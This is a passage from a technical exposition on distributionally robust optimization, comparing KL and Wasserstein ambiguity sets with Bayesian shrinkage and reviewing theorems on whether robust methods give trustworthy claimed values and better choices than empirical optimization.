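The argument above assumes that all options have the same number of observations. This is true of portfolios evaluated on the same past months, but often not of treatments in an experiment. Suppose two treatments each succeeded half the time, one with 100 users and the other with 10,000. A KL radius of 0.02 deducts 0.10 from both, which is 2 standard errors for the small group and 20 for the large one. To deduct the same number of standard errors from each, the analyst has to give each treatment a radius of ρ divided by its number of users.

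The correction also depends on which outcomes Q may include. Lam, like Duchi and colleagues, allows only outcomes that appear in the data, so the earlier option with three successes in three trials still gets no deduction. Some versions of the KL set also allow unseen outcomes. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) point out that such a set of radius δ lets Q put a probability of 1 − e^(−δ) on any outcome. The three-for-three option then gets a deduction, but if losses are unbounded, every option's worst case is minus infinity.

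One variant of DRO, which has no fixed radius, minimizes the expected reward plus 1/k times the divergence from P̂, over all distributions on the observed outcomes. Distant distributions therefore rarely give the minimum, and a larger k means more caution. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) uses this version. With KL divergence and a small k, the deduction is about ks²/2, where s² is the variance, so an option with twice the standard deviation loses four times as much. If k is proportional to 1/n, the deduction is a fixed multiple of the squared standard error.

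### Wasserstein sets and the size of the weights

Let L be the largest change in reward per unit change in the uncertain quantity ξ, known as the Lipschitz constant. In a Wasserstein set of radius ε, probability mass moves by an average distance of at most ε, which can lower the expected reward by at most εL, so

worst-case expected reward ≥ average reward − εL.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) derives this bound from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The bound is exact if the reward is concave in ξ and ξ can take any value. A sequence of distributions can then approach the worst case by moving an ever smaller share of one past observation's probability ever further away, which amounts to an extremely rare but enormous loss.

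For a portfolio with weights x and returns ξ, the reward is the sum of each weight times its return, and L is a norm of the weights, which measures their overall size. DRO maximizes the average return minus ε‖x‖. Suppose two funds each returned an average of 5 percent a year over 25 years, one with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the other with 40. The standard errors of their averages are 0.2 and 8 points. A Wasserstein radius of 1 point deducts 1 point from each fund, which is 5 standard errors for the steady fund and an eighth of a standard error for the volatile one. Because the deduction is the same for both, it doesn't help distinguish a reliable average from a lucky one. An analyst could correct this by measuring distance in units of each fund's standard error, but the information about noise would then come from the analyst's choice of distance.

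With other Wasserstein distances, the deduction uses a different slope. The type-2 distance limits the root-mean-square movement of the mass instead of the average movement. In a result that Kuhn and colleagues adapt in part from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017), the deduction for a small radius is ε times the root-mean-square slope of the reward at the past observations. This deduction still need not grow in proportion to the noise in the estimated reward. The forecaster from the previous section receives the reward −(x − ξ)² and forecasts the average of past values, so the root-mean-square slope is twice the standard deviation of ξ. If that standard deviation rises tenfold, the deduction also rises tenfold, but the noise rises a hundredfold.

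In machine learning, the Wasserstein deduction turns out to be a familiar penalty. A model that fits its training data too closely often predicts new data badly, and developers commonly counter this with regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, derive such penalties from DRO. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y by a weighted sum w·z of features z, and its loss is the absolute error. Let the ambiguity set move the features but not the outcomes. Moving the features by a distance d changes the error by at most ‖w‖d, so the robust problem is to minimize

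average error on the data + ε‖w‖.

The radius becomes the strength of the penalty, and the distance on the features determines its norm. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in Lasso regression. If distance is Euclidean, the penalty is the Euclidean length of w.

The same equivalence holds for logistic regression, and therefore for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Training this reward model against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set that leaves people's recorded choices unchanged is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the weights.

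Such a penalty can greatly reduce over-optimism. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) compares regressions on problems with known true coefficients. With 700 training examples, ordinary least squares had a mean squared error of 14 on its training data and 699 on new data. A square-root Lasso, with a penalty strength derived from a Wasserstein set, had errors of 104 and 103. The penalty brought the training error close to the error on new data and also improved the predictions.

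Most of this benefit comes from having a penalty at all. With 700 examples, choosing the penalty's strength by cross-validation gave an error of 100 on new data, slightly better than the Wasserstein choice. With 10,000 examples, the Wasserstein choice was better, with an error of 95 against 99 for cross-validation.

The radius has to shrink at a suitable rate as data come in. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues explain that if a Wasserstein set is built to contain the true distribution, its radius falls roughly as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of features. With 10 features, halving the radius takes about 2,000 times as much data. Halving a radius proportional to 1/√n takes only four times as much, and later theory supports this faster rate even though the set is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably. The resulting deduction from the reward estimate shrinks at the same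 rate as a standard error, although its size need not match the noise of any particular option.

### From a penalty to a prior

Regularization also has a Bayesian interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the weights is proportional to the likelihood of the data times the prior density. Taking logarithms gives

log posterior = log-likelihood + log prior + a constant.

If the log-likelihood measures fit, maximizing fit minus penalty finds the highest point of a posterior whose prior density is proportional to e^(−penalty). A squared Euclidean penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, and a penalty on absolute values to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal one. In both cases, a stronger penalty means a narrower prior.

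The proof that Bayesian shrinkage removes the expected disappointment does not always apply to Wasserstein DRO. It relies on the posterior mean, while the penalized fit gives the most probable value. The two are equal when the posterior is normal, but not in general.

Suppose an option's true value μ has the Laplace prior ½e^(−|μ|), and its estimate is 1 with a standard error of 1. The most probable value maximizes −(1 − μ)²/2 − |μ|. For positive μ the slope of this expression is −μ, so the maximum is at zero. The posterior mean is 0.50, so options with this estimate are worth 0.50 on average, but the penalized fit, which is the most probable value, is zero. At an estimate of 4, both values are about 3.

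Under this prior, the worst-case rule and the posterior mean agree at high estimates because the prior's upper tail falls in proportion to e^(−λμ), with λ = 1 here, so each further unit of value makes an option rarer by the same factor. Multiplying this tail by a normal likelihood centred at the estimate V, with standard error σ, gives another normal curve centred at V − λσ². Bayes' rule therefore deducts the same amount, λσ², from every high estimate. To a first approximation, the version of DRO that Gotoh and colleagues use makes the same deduction if k = 2λ/n.

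The match still depends on choosing k to fit the real spread of options. Choosing k or a radius to reach a 95 percent confidence level does not estimate that spread, so the implied prior may be far too narrow or too wide.

### Shrinkage against the worst prior

DRO can also produce shrinkage directly. Suppose an analyst is unsure of the prior or the noise and chooses the estimator with the lowest worst-case mean squared error over a Wasserstein set. Kuhn and colleagues explain that in many such problems, the robust solution is the best response to one distribution in the set, called the least favourable distribution. They cite work by Nguyen and co-authors showing that, for a type-2 Wasserstein set around a normal reference, the least favourable distribution is also normal. The best estimator for a normal distribution is the posterior mean m + α(V − m), so the robust estimator is also a shrinkage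 estimator, with a different α.

Suppose the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, so α is 0.5. If the analyst knows the noise distribution but allows the prior to be wrong by a type-2 distance of 0.5, the least favourable prior is the widest one, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the robust α rises to 0.69. If the analyst instead knows the prior but allows the noise distribution to be wrong by the same distance, the worst noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, and α falls to 0.31.

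In the earlier example with three options, the winning estimate averaged 1.20 and the winner's true value averaged 0.60. If the reference is correct, the estimator that is robust to a wrong prior gives the winner an average value of 0.83, which is 0.23 too high, while the one that is robust to wrong noise gives 0.37, which is 0.23 too low. More robustness can therefore mean less shrinkage and a larger optimizer's curse, because the least favourable distribution maximizes squared error, and winners need not be overestimated under it.

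### Three options with unequal noise

In a small example that shows how the two methods differ, the true values come from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates have normal errors of known size. For DRO, the reference distribution for each option's value is normal, with the estimate as its mean and the standard error as its standard deviation. The KL formula is then exact, and a radius of δ deducts √(2δ) standard errors. A radius of 0.125 deducts 0.5 standard errors, and a radius of 0.5 deducts 1.0.

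| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Standard error | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Deduction that gives the posterior mean, in standard errors | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| DRO value at 0.5 standard errors | 2.00 | 1.75 | −2.00 |
| DRO value at 1.0 standard errors | 1.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 |

Shrinkage picks B. DRO with the smaller radius picks A and values it at 2.0, although options with A's estimate and standard error are worth 0.6 on average. With the larger radius, DRO picks B and values it at 1.5, slightly less than B's posterior mean of 1.6. The choice switches from A to B at two thirds of a standard error, or a radius of 0.22. Beyond that point DRO keeps choosing B, but the value it assigns to B continues to fall, reaching 1.02 at 1.96 standard errors.

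A Wasserstein set that deducts the same amount from all three options would choose A at every radius.

No single radius reproduces the posterior means, because the three options need different deductions. In general, the number of standard errors that Bayes' rule deducts is

(V − m)σ/(τ² + σ²),

where V is the estimate, σ its standard error, and m and τ the mean and standard deviation of the prior. It depends on how far the estimate lies above the prior mean, which does not enter the DRO formula. For C, which lies below the prior mean, Bayes' rule raises the estimate, and DRO never does this.

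As a result, DRO gets some choices wrong at every radius. Suppose the only options are C and a new option D, which has an estimate of −0.5 and a standard error of 0.5. D's posterior mean is −0.4 and C's is −0.2, so C is the better choice. Empirical optimization picks D because its estimate is higher. DRO also picks D, and a larger radius increases D's lead because DRO penalizes C more for its noise, even though that noise is a reason to discount C's bad result.

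The two deductions also shrink at different rates as data accumulate. Suppose B's estimate is still 2.0 after a hundred times as many observations, so its standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The deduction under Bayes' rule falls from 0.4 to 0.005. DRO at 0.8 standard errors, which matched Bayes' rule exactly before, now deducts 0.04, eight times as much as Bayes' rule. Deducting a fixed number of standard errors suits options that are all about equally good. If they differ by more than the noise, the optimizer's curse fades faster than the standard error, so a radius proportional to 1/n, which keeps that number fixed, makes the claimed value too low.

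## Theorems on whether the claimed value can be trusted

DRO's deduction matches the Bayesian one only in special cases, so DRO does not generally make the claimed value right on average. Most theorems in its favour instead concern the probability that the claimed value is higher than the true one. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compare all methods for which this probability falls at a given exponential rate as data accumulate. They prove that the least conservative of these, the one that claims the highest values, is a form of DRO.

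### The least conservative method

In this setting, the uncertain quantity ξ has a finite number d of possible outcomes, and the decision-maker has n independent observations of it. A method is any rule for computing a claimed value for each option from the observed frequencies and choosing the option with the highest claimed value. The claimed values must change continuously with the frequencies, but the rule does not have to involve a worst case.

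The user chooses a rate δ, and the probability that a claimed value is too high must fall roughly as e^(−δn) or faster, whatever the true distribution is. The uncorrected average reward fails this requirement even when there is only one option, and so no selection, because it is too high about half the time however large n is.

A method can easily meet the requirement by claiming very little. As Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) point out in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, a method that predicts an infinite cost for every option is never too optimistic, but it is no help in choosing. Van Parys and colleagues therefore look for the highest claimed values that still meet the requirement. There might have been no single answer, with one method claiming more on some data sets and another on others. But they find one method that claims at least as much as any other eligible method, for every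 option and every data set. Its claimed value for option x is

min over Q of E_Q[r(x, ξ)], subject to Σ P̂(i) ln(P̂(i)/Q(i)) ≤ δ.

This is DRO with a KL ambiguity set, and the radius of the set is the decay rate δ.

### Why the radius equals the rate

The proof uses Sanov's theorem. By this theorem, if n samples are drawn from a distribution P, the probability that their frequencies are close to another distribution P′ is roughly e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence Σ P′(i) ln(P′(i)/P(i)). Suppose an option truly succeeds 40 percent of the time. For an even split between success and failure, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.0204. The probability that at least half of n trials succeed therefore falls roughly as e^(−0.0204n), or by a factor of about 8 for every further 100 trials.

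Now suppose half of the trials succeeded, and the analyst uses DRO with a radius of 0.0204. The claimed value is then 0.4, the lowest success rate in the ambiguity set. This is too high only if the true rate is below 0.4, and in that case the probability that at least half of the trials succeed falls faster than e^(−0.0204n) as the number of trials n grows.

If the divergence of the observed frequencies from the true distribution is at most δ, the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, so no option's claimed value exceeds its true value. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of a larger divergence falls roughly as e^(−δn).

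No method can claim more and still meet the requirement. Suppose a rival method claims 0.42 instead of 0.40 when half of the trials succeed. If the true rate is 0.41, this claim is too high, and continuity ensures that the rival also claims more than 0.41 when the split is nearly even. The divergence of an even split from 0.41 is only 0.0165, so the rival's probability of disappointment falls more slowly than required.

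In this formula the observed distribution P̂ comes first in the divergence and supplies the weights. Much of the earlier literature puts Q first, which excludes any distribution that gives probability to an outcome not yet observed. The order matters for the option with three successes in three trials. With P̂ first, the set contains every success rate down to e^(−δ), so the claimed value is e^(−δ). An option with a true rate below e^(−δ) would succeed in all n trials with a probability below e^(−δn), as the guarantee requires. For δ = 1, the claimed value is 0.37, and an option worth less than that has a chance below 5 percent of three successes in a row.

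An option that fails once in a thousand trials will usually show no failures in 100 trials. With Q first, the claimed value is then 1, which is too high for any option that can fail. The rarer the failures, the more slowly the probability of disappointment falls as trials are added. Liu and colleagues prove that if a method never claims less than the worst reward in the data, no positive rate of decay holds for all distributions. No version of DRO that considers only observed outcomes can therefore guarantee such a rate.

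### What the guarantee costs

When δ is small, the deduction is about √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the observed rewards, as in the previous section's variance formula. That formula applies only if every possible outcome has occurred.

If δ stays fixed, the deduction does not shrink as data accumulate, so the claimed value stays too low even with unlimited data. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) describes a direct trade-off between the predicted cost and the probability of disappointment. In its simulations, the logarithm of this probability falls almost exactly linearly with sample size, so the exponential rate describes the methods' behavior well.

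Few users need the probability of error to fall exponentially. A user who accepts a 5 percent probability of error at every sample size n can use a radius proportional to 1/n. The optimality theorem does not cover this case, but Bennouna and Van Parys cite related results that support a penalty proportional to the standard deviation when the probability is allowed to fall more slowly.

Van Parys and colleagues also show that, for finite samples, the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d × e^(−δn). This bound is far too loose for choosing a radius in practice. With two outcomes and δ = 0.02, it drops below 5 percent only at about 820 observations, where the deduction is 5.7 standard errors and the actual probability of disappointment for a single option is less than one in ten million. With ten outcomes, it drops below 5 percent only at about 4,300 observations.

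A version of the theorem also covers the chosen option, but it compares methods by the claimed value of their choice, not its true value. Kuhn and colleagues cite this result in their tutorial on Wasserstein sets when they call DRO "in some precise sense optimal" for turning data into decisions. The result shows only that DRO gives the highest claimed value among methods that meet the same limit on disappointment. Another method that meets that limit could make better choices.

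### A bound for one option fails for the winner

Suppose an analyst subtracts 1.64 standard errors from each option's estimate to get a lower bound on its true value. If the errors are normal, the bound for an option fixed in advance is too high only 5 percent of the time. But the analyst picks the option with the highest bound, which favours options whose bounds are too high. If all options have the same true value, the winner's claimed value is too high whenever at least one bound is. With 100 options and independent errors, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent.

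DRO has the same problem because it ranks options by their worst-case values, which contain the same errors as the raw estimates. A fixed penalty lowers all of these values, but the largest error still grows with the number of options in the same way. The table shows this for options with equal true values and independent normal errors. All figures except the probabilities are in standard errors.

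| Options | Expected disappointment after a penalty of 1 | Probability that the claimed value is too high | Penalty that limits this probability to 5 percent | Expected disappointment after that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 16% | 1.64 | −1.64 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 40% | 2.12 | −1.27 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 82% | 2.57 | −1.03 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 99% | 2.93 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 1.51 | Almost 100% | 3.28 | −0.78 |

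A penalty of one standard error slightly overcorrects for the bias with 3 options but leaves most of it with 100. With 3 options, the claimed value is too low on average but still too high 40 percent of the time.

The usual fix is a uniform bound, which limits the probability that at least one option's claimed value is too high. This covers the winner, whichever option it is. The simplest way to get such a bound is to divide the permitted 5 percent chance of failure equally among the options. With 100 options, each may fail 0.05 percent of the time, which requires a penalty of 3.29 standard errors, almost the same as the exact 3.28 in the table. In DRO, the winner among 100 options requires a KL radius of about 5.4/n, four times the radius of about 1.35/n that is enough for one option fixed in advance.

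The last column shows that the uniform bound overcorrects. With 3 options, the uncorrected claimed value is 0.85 too high on average, and the bound makes it 1.27 too low. The bound is even further off when the options differ, because the penalty does not depend on how far apart they are. If the three options lie three standard errors apart, the original bias is less than 0.1, and the corrected value is more than 2 too low.

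Dividing 5 percent among the options works only if there are finitely many. A choice of quantity or portfolio can have infinitely many options, so the usual approach replaces their number with a measure of complexity, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which describes how many different patterns the options' rewards can form on a given number of observations. Liu and colleagues object that these bounds are often loose and that the complexity can be hard to estimate or even infinite.

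The theorem in *From Data to Decisions* does not depend on the number of options. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, no option's claimed value exceeds its true value. The number of options also does not change the exponential rate, because 100 × e^(−δn) falls at the same rate as e^(−δn). It still matters in a finite sample, and it can increase d, the number of possible outcomes. If an analyst tests ten treatments separately and each either succeeds or fails, a joint observation of all ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and the finite-sample bound is then useless at any realistic sample size.

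### Wasserstein sets and the number of dimensions

Kuhn and colleagues give a finite-sample guarantee, based on Wasserstein sets, for uncertain quantities that can take a continuum of values, such as asset returns. It assumes independent observations from a distribution in which extreme values are sufficiently rare. With a large enough radius, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the permitted probability of error. Whenever it does, the claimed value of every option, including the chosen one, is no higher than its true value.

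The required radius depends heavily on the number m of uncertain quantities. For more than two of them, and the Wasserstein distance used so far, it is proportional to

(ln(c/η)/n)^(1/m)

once n is large, where c is a constant that depends on m and on how rare extreme values are. Halving the radius takes 2^m times as much data. That is 8 times as much for three quantities and about a thousand times as much for ten. (The earlier regression with ten features needed twice that, because its outcome counts as an eleventh quantity.)

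This rate is slow because the points of the empirical distribution are sparse in high dimensions. If 1,024 points are evenly spaced on a line of length 1, they lie about a thousandth apart. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the same number of points leaves only one for each smaller cube with sides of length one half. Most of the probability mass then has to move a long way to turn the points into a smooth distribution. Kuhn and colleagues note that even the best possible placement of the points does not improve the rate.

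But the decision-maker needs only the expected rewards of the options, which are much easier to estimate than the whole distribution. With ten assets, going from 100 observations to 10,000 cuts the standard error of a given portfolio's average return to a tenth, but the radius needed to cover the true distribution falls only to 63 percent of its former size. The deduction for that portfolio is proportional to the radius, so it grows relative to the actual sampling error as observations are added. Bennouna and Van Parys likewise warn that Wasserstein sets may have to be so large that they protect inefficiently against sampling error.

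Covering the true distribution is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius of order √(ln m/n) is enough under extra conditions, including a continuous distribution and a smoothly varying family of options. Going from m = 10 uncertain quantities to 100 then raises the radius by only about 40 percent. This result is much closer to what a practical user needs, but it restricts the options in a way the covering argument does not.

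### Smoothed sets for continuous outcomes

KL sets have a different problem with continuous outcomes. A continuous distribution gives every single value a probability of zero, including the values in the data, so its KL divergence from the data is infinite and no KL set with a finite radius contains it.

This does no harm for one fixed option. The exponential guarantee still holds, because it only requires the set to include some distribution under which that option's expected reward is no higher than its true value. For the chosen option, however, Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail completely. They construct a problem with outcomes spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a continuous family of options. For every radius below ln 2 (about 0.69), the claimed value of the chosen option is too high with probability 1, regardless of the sample size. A radius of ln 2 is very large,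 since the small-radius formula would give a deduction of more than one standard deviation.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Let each option's reward be a wave between −1 and 1 that averages zero over all outcomes, and let the options include waves of every frequency. For almost any finite data set, some wave is close to its peak at every observation, so its estimated reward is close to 1. Every distribution in a KL set of radius δ keeps at least e^(−δ) of its probability on the observed points, and the worst one puts the rest at a trough. The worst-case reward is then about 2e^(−δ) − 1, which is above the true value of zero whenever δ is below ln 2.

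To repair the guarantee, Liu and colleagues smooth the divergence. Their ambiguity set contains a distribution P if some distribution Q lies within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data and has a KL divergence of at most δ from P. The analyst first lets the observed points move slightly, then applies the KL set. A wave that peaks at every observation loses its advantage because the points can move to a nearby trough. For any positive ε, the exponential guarantee holds for all options at once if the outcomes lie in a bounded region and the rewards meet a mild continuity condition. As ε approaches zero, the claimed values approach the highest that any method with this guarantee could give.

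The analyst does not need to know how complex the family of options is, but the space of outcomes now matters instead. For a closely related kind of smoothing, the probability that any claimed value is too high is at most

(8/ε)^C × e^(−δn),

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 that it takes to cover all possible outcomes. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, C is 10, and at δ = 0.02 the bound falls below 5 percent at about 2,300 observations. With ε = 0.01 it takes about 34,000. In a ten-dimensional cube with ε = 0.1, C is more than a trillion. Liu and colleagues also expect the claimed values to become very sensitive to ε when the family of options is complex. Smoothing thus rescues the theorem for continuous outcomes, but a user with many uncertain quantities still cannot get a useful finite-sample guarantee from it.

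### Under-promising and over-delivering

Kuhn and colleagues write that ordinary optimization over-promises and under-delivers, while robust decisions "under-promise and over-deliver" if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. Their statement is correct under that condition.

However, "over-deliver" compares the result only with the claimed value, and DRO can give the decision-maker a safer forecast without any additional reward. In the example of three options worth nothing, with the table's penalty of 2.12 standard errors, the claimed value averages −1.27 under DRO and 0.85 under empirical optimization. The actual value is 0 under both, since the penalty is the same for every option and both methods therefore pick the same one.

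A limit on the probability of disappointment also does not determine the average error. If a claimed value is 1 too low in 95 percent of cases and 30 too high in the other 5 percent, it meets the 95 percent guarantee but is still 0.55 too high on average. This can happen when large losses are rare enough to be missing from most data sets. With normal errors, the claimed value is too low on average, as in the last column of the table. The Bayesian posterior mean removes the average error only if the prior is right, whereas the DRO guarantee needs no prior.

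Van Parys and colleagues justify a one-sided guarantee by arguing that underestimated costs do more harm than overestimated ones. This is reasonable for a firm that would go bankrupt if a project earned less than planned, but less convincing for a firm deciding whether to replace a product whose value it knows. Suppose three new versions are each truly better than the current one by half a standard error. With the penalty of 2.12, the firm adopts one of them 15 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if it uses the raw estimates. If all three are instead worse by half a standard error, the penalty cuts the chance of a mistaken switch from 67 percent to about 1 percent.

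## Theorems on whether the choice itself improves

A safe claimed value doesn't show that DRO chooses better than empirical optimization. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that in a large class of problems neither regularization nor DRO noticeably reduces regret once there is plenty of data. Many researchers have hoped that DRO would choose better, because decisions fitted closely to past data often do badly on new data. Kuhn and colleagues mention that Michaud described this problem in 1989 as the "error maximization effect" of portfolio optimization.

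### What the theorem assumes

Lam considers decisions with a fixed number of components, such as ten portfolio weights, as the number n of independent observations grows. The expected reward has a smooth peak at the best decision x*, and the chosen decision changes smoothly with the data and with the amount of caution, λ. This λ is the radius of a Wasserstein set, or the square root of the radius of a KL or chi-squared set. At λ = 0 the method is empirical optimization, and λ must shrink to zero as n grows.

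The last condition excludes the fixed-radius KL set that is optimal for claimed values. With a fixed radius, the chosen decision usually stays some distance from x* however much data there is, so its regret does not fall to zero. The smoothness condition excludes choices among a few separate options, such as the three in Smith and Winkler's example, where a small change in the data can change which option is chosen.

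Under these assumptions, the chosen decision is approximately

x* + e + λK.

Here e is the sampling error of empirical optimization, which is roughly normal, averages zero and shrinks like 1/√n. K is the direction and rate at which caution moves the decision. Because the expected reward is flat at its peak, regret grows with the square of the distance from x*. If the decision is a single number and the peak has curvature c, the regret is approximately

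(c/2)(e + λK)² = (c/2)e² + cλKe + (c/2)λ²K².

Empirical optimization has a regret of (c/2)e², where e is the sampling error. Caution adds (c/2)λ²K², which is never negative, and cλKe, which lowers regret when the shift offsets the sampling error and raises it otherwise. The cλKe term averages to zero because the distribution of e is symmetric about zero.

The forecaster from earlier sections, whose reward is −(x − ξ)², shows the size of the effect. Suppose ξ is exponential with mean 10 and variance 100, so the best forecast is 10. With 100 observations, the sample mean has a standard error of 1, so the expected regret of empirical optimization is 1. DRO with a chi-squared set puts extra weight on the cases with the largest errors, which here are the rare high values, so it raises the forecast. If the radius is set to deduct 1.96 standard errors from the estimated reward, the large-sample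 formula gives a rise of about 1.4.

The rise increases the regret from 1 to 5.7 if the average is 1 too high, and reduces it from 1 to 0.15 if the average is 1 too low. The mean of these two regrets is 2.9. The expected regret over all data sets is also 2.9, almost three times that of empirical optimization.

If ξ had a symmetric distribution instead, large errors would be equally common on both sides and K would be zero. Lam excludes this case because the comparison then depends on smaller terms.

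### How fast the radius shrinks

The effect of caution on regret depends on how quickly λ shrinks compared with the sampling error. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the extra terms become negligible and DRO has the same regret as empirical optimization to first order. If λ shrinks more slowly, the shift eventually outweighs the sampling error, and DRO's regret becomes many times larger than that of empirical optimization. If λ shrinks exactly like 1/√n, the shift and the sampling error both matter at every sample size.

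For KL and chi-squared sets, the radius is usually set proportional to 1/n so that it deducts a fixed number of standard errors. With that radius, λ shrinks like 1/√n, so the forecaster who wants a 95 percent bound has almost three times the regret at every large sample size, not only at 100 observations.

A Wasserstein set large enough to contain the true distribution does worse. With ten uncertain quantities, increasing the number of observations from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the set's radius only to 63 percent. The regret from the shift falls with the square of the radius, so it drops to about 40 percent of its original value, while the regret of empirical optimization drops to 1 percent.

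Lam's conclusion covers more than average regret. In all three cases, the regret of empirical optimization is at least as good in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who wants low regret, and for whom each further unit of regret is at least as bad as the one before, would therefore prefer empirical optimization or be indifferent, whether they care only about the average or especially fear large regrets. The proof uses an equivalent definition, in which the worse regret has the same distribution as the better one plus an amount that is never negative and noise that averages zero. In the formula above, (c/2)λ²K² is the added amount and cλKe is the noise.

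The theorem also holds for decisions with constraints, such as a budget, if the constraints that limit the best decision also limit the chosen one. A Bayesian version shows that maximizing the posterior expected reward performs the same as empirical optimization to first order, because a fixed prior has less influence as data accumulate.

### The small gain from ridge regression

Ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty on the weights, seems to contradict the theorem. Statisticians have known since the 1980s that a well-chosen penalty reduces the mean squared error of a regression, even in large samples. When the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, this error equals the expected regret.

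The forecaster's problem has a simple version of the same gain. Suppose the forecaster multiplies the average of n observations by 1 − λ, which pulls it towards zero. The expected regret is then

(1 − λ)² × 100/n + λ² × 100.

The second 100 is the square of the true mean. The best λ is 1/(n + 1), which reduces the expected regret from 100/n to 100/(n + 1). With 20 observations the regret falls from 5 to 4.76, and with 100 observations from 1 to 0.99. The gain is about 100/n², which is too small to appear in Lam's comparison of terms of order 1/n.

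Lam adds that this gain is much smaller than the random differences between data sets. With 100 observations, the pull typically raises or lowers the regret by about 0.2, twenty times the average gain. These changes largely cancel over many data sets, so someone who cares about average reward still benefits slightly. However, the forecaster would have to know the true mean to find the best λ.

### Less variance at little cost in reward

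In their work on calibrating DRO, Gotoh and colleagues argue that expected reward is the wrong measure of what DRO achieves. They study a version of DRO without a fixed radius, where a larger k means more caution. For small k, the variance of the reward in a future case falls in proportion to k, while moving away from the best decision lowers expected reward only in proportion to k². A further effect of order k/n can raise or lower expected reward.

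The variance changes faster because the expected reward is flat at its peak, where the variance usually still has a slope. If the forecaster with exponential data raises the forecast from 10 to 10.1, the expected reward falls by 0.01 percent and the variance by 1 percent. Raising it to 11 lowers the expected reward by 1 percent and the variance by 9.5 percent.

Gotoh and colleagues report similar trade-offs on real data, estimated by resampling. In a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, a small amount of caution improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1 percent and reduced its variance by 33 percent. With ten industry portfolios and 50 months of returns, no amount of caution improved the investor's expected utility, even though so few months leave the distribution of returns very uncertain. One setting reduced the variance of utility by 42 percent while lowering its expected value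 by 0.07 percent. Ambiguity sets with the usual confidence levels of 90, 95 or 99 percent led to much more conservative portfolios.

Lam objects that the reward function should already include any dislike the decision-maker has of variable results. Variation between cases also averages out when a firm applies one decision to many future cases. The objection is strong if those cases come from the same distribution as the data, but Gotoh and colleagues are more concerned with errors in that distribution. A small change to the distribution, as measured by KL or chi-squared divergence, can lower the expected reward by an amount proportional to the reward's standard deviation, so a decision with less variance loses less if the model is wrong.

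### When optimism does better

In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) also consider the opposite of DRO, a best-case method that chooses the decision with the highest expected reward under a favourable distribution, with a penalty for moving far from the data. They prove that, except in a special case where the leading effect is zero, either a little caution or a little optimism gives a higher expected reward than empirical optimization (also called sample average approximation, or SAA).

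Optimism can help because changing the objective also changes how much the decision varies from one data set to the next. If caution makes the decision vary more, a little optimism makes it vary less, which raises the expected reward. As in ridge regression, the best amount of caution or optimism is of order 1/n and the gain is of order 1/n², so the result is consistent with Lam's theorem.

In their inventory simulation, a shop buys goods for 9 and sells them for 10, and unsold goods are worthless. Demand is above 250 in 90 percent of cases, by 10 on average, and below it in the rest, by about 60 on average. Over 5,000 data sets of 30 observations, empirical optimization earned an average of 189, and optimizing with the best amount of optimism earned 193. No amount of caution beat empirical optimization. The exact gain is uncertain because the simulated 193 must be slightly too high. Even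 the best order, 250, earns only about 191 on average under this demand distribution.

The shop would also have to work out from its own data whether to be cautious or optimistic. With 30 observations, the bootstrap gave the right answer in 88 percent of trials. With 15, it was right in 49 percent, no better than a coin toss. Wrongly choosing optimism does extra harm, because best-case decisions increase the variance of the reward.

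### Where robustness can still improve a choice

Lam's theorem compares only the leading terms, so it does not establish what happens with few observations. Gotoh and colleagues also derive their result from an expansion for large n, so it is not a small-sample guarantee either. Yang and Yuan (2026) report in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* that Jiang and Pananjady showed the same year that empirical optimization can be far from optimal at realistic sample sizes, even in smooth problems. Jiang and Pananjady's remedy is to reduce the variance of the solution, not to use DRO. Lam also mentions methods for particular inventory problems that provably beat empirical optimization at every sample size, but there is no general proof that DRO does so.

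Proofs of benefit exist for decisions with very many quantities. A Lasso penalty helps when only a few of many features matter, and some Wasserstein sets share this benefit because they are equivalent to such a penalty. The gain depends on the problem having this structure, and the earlier regression with 700 examples shows how large it can be.

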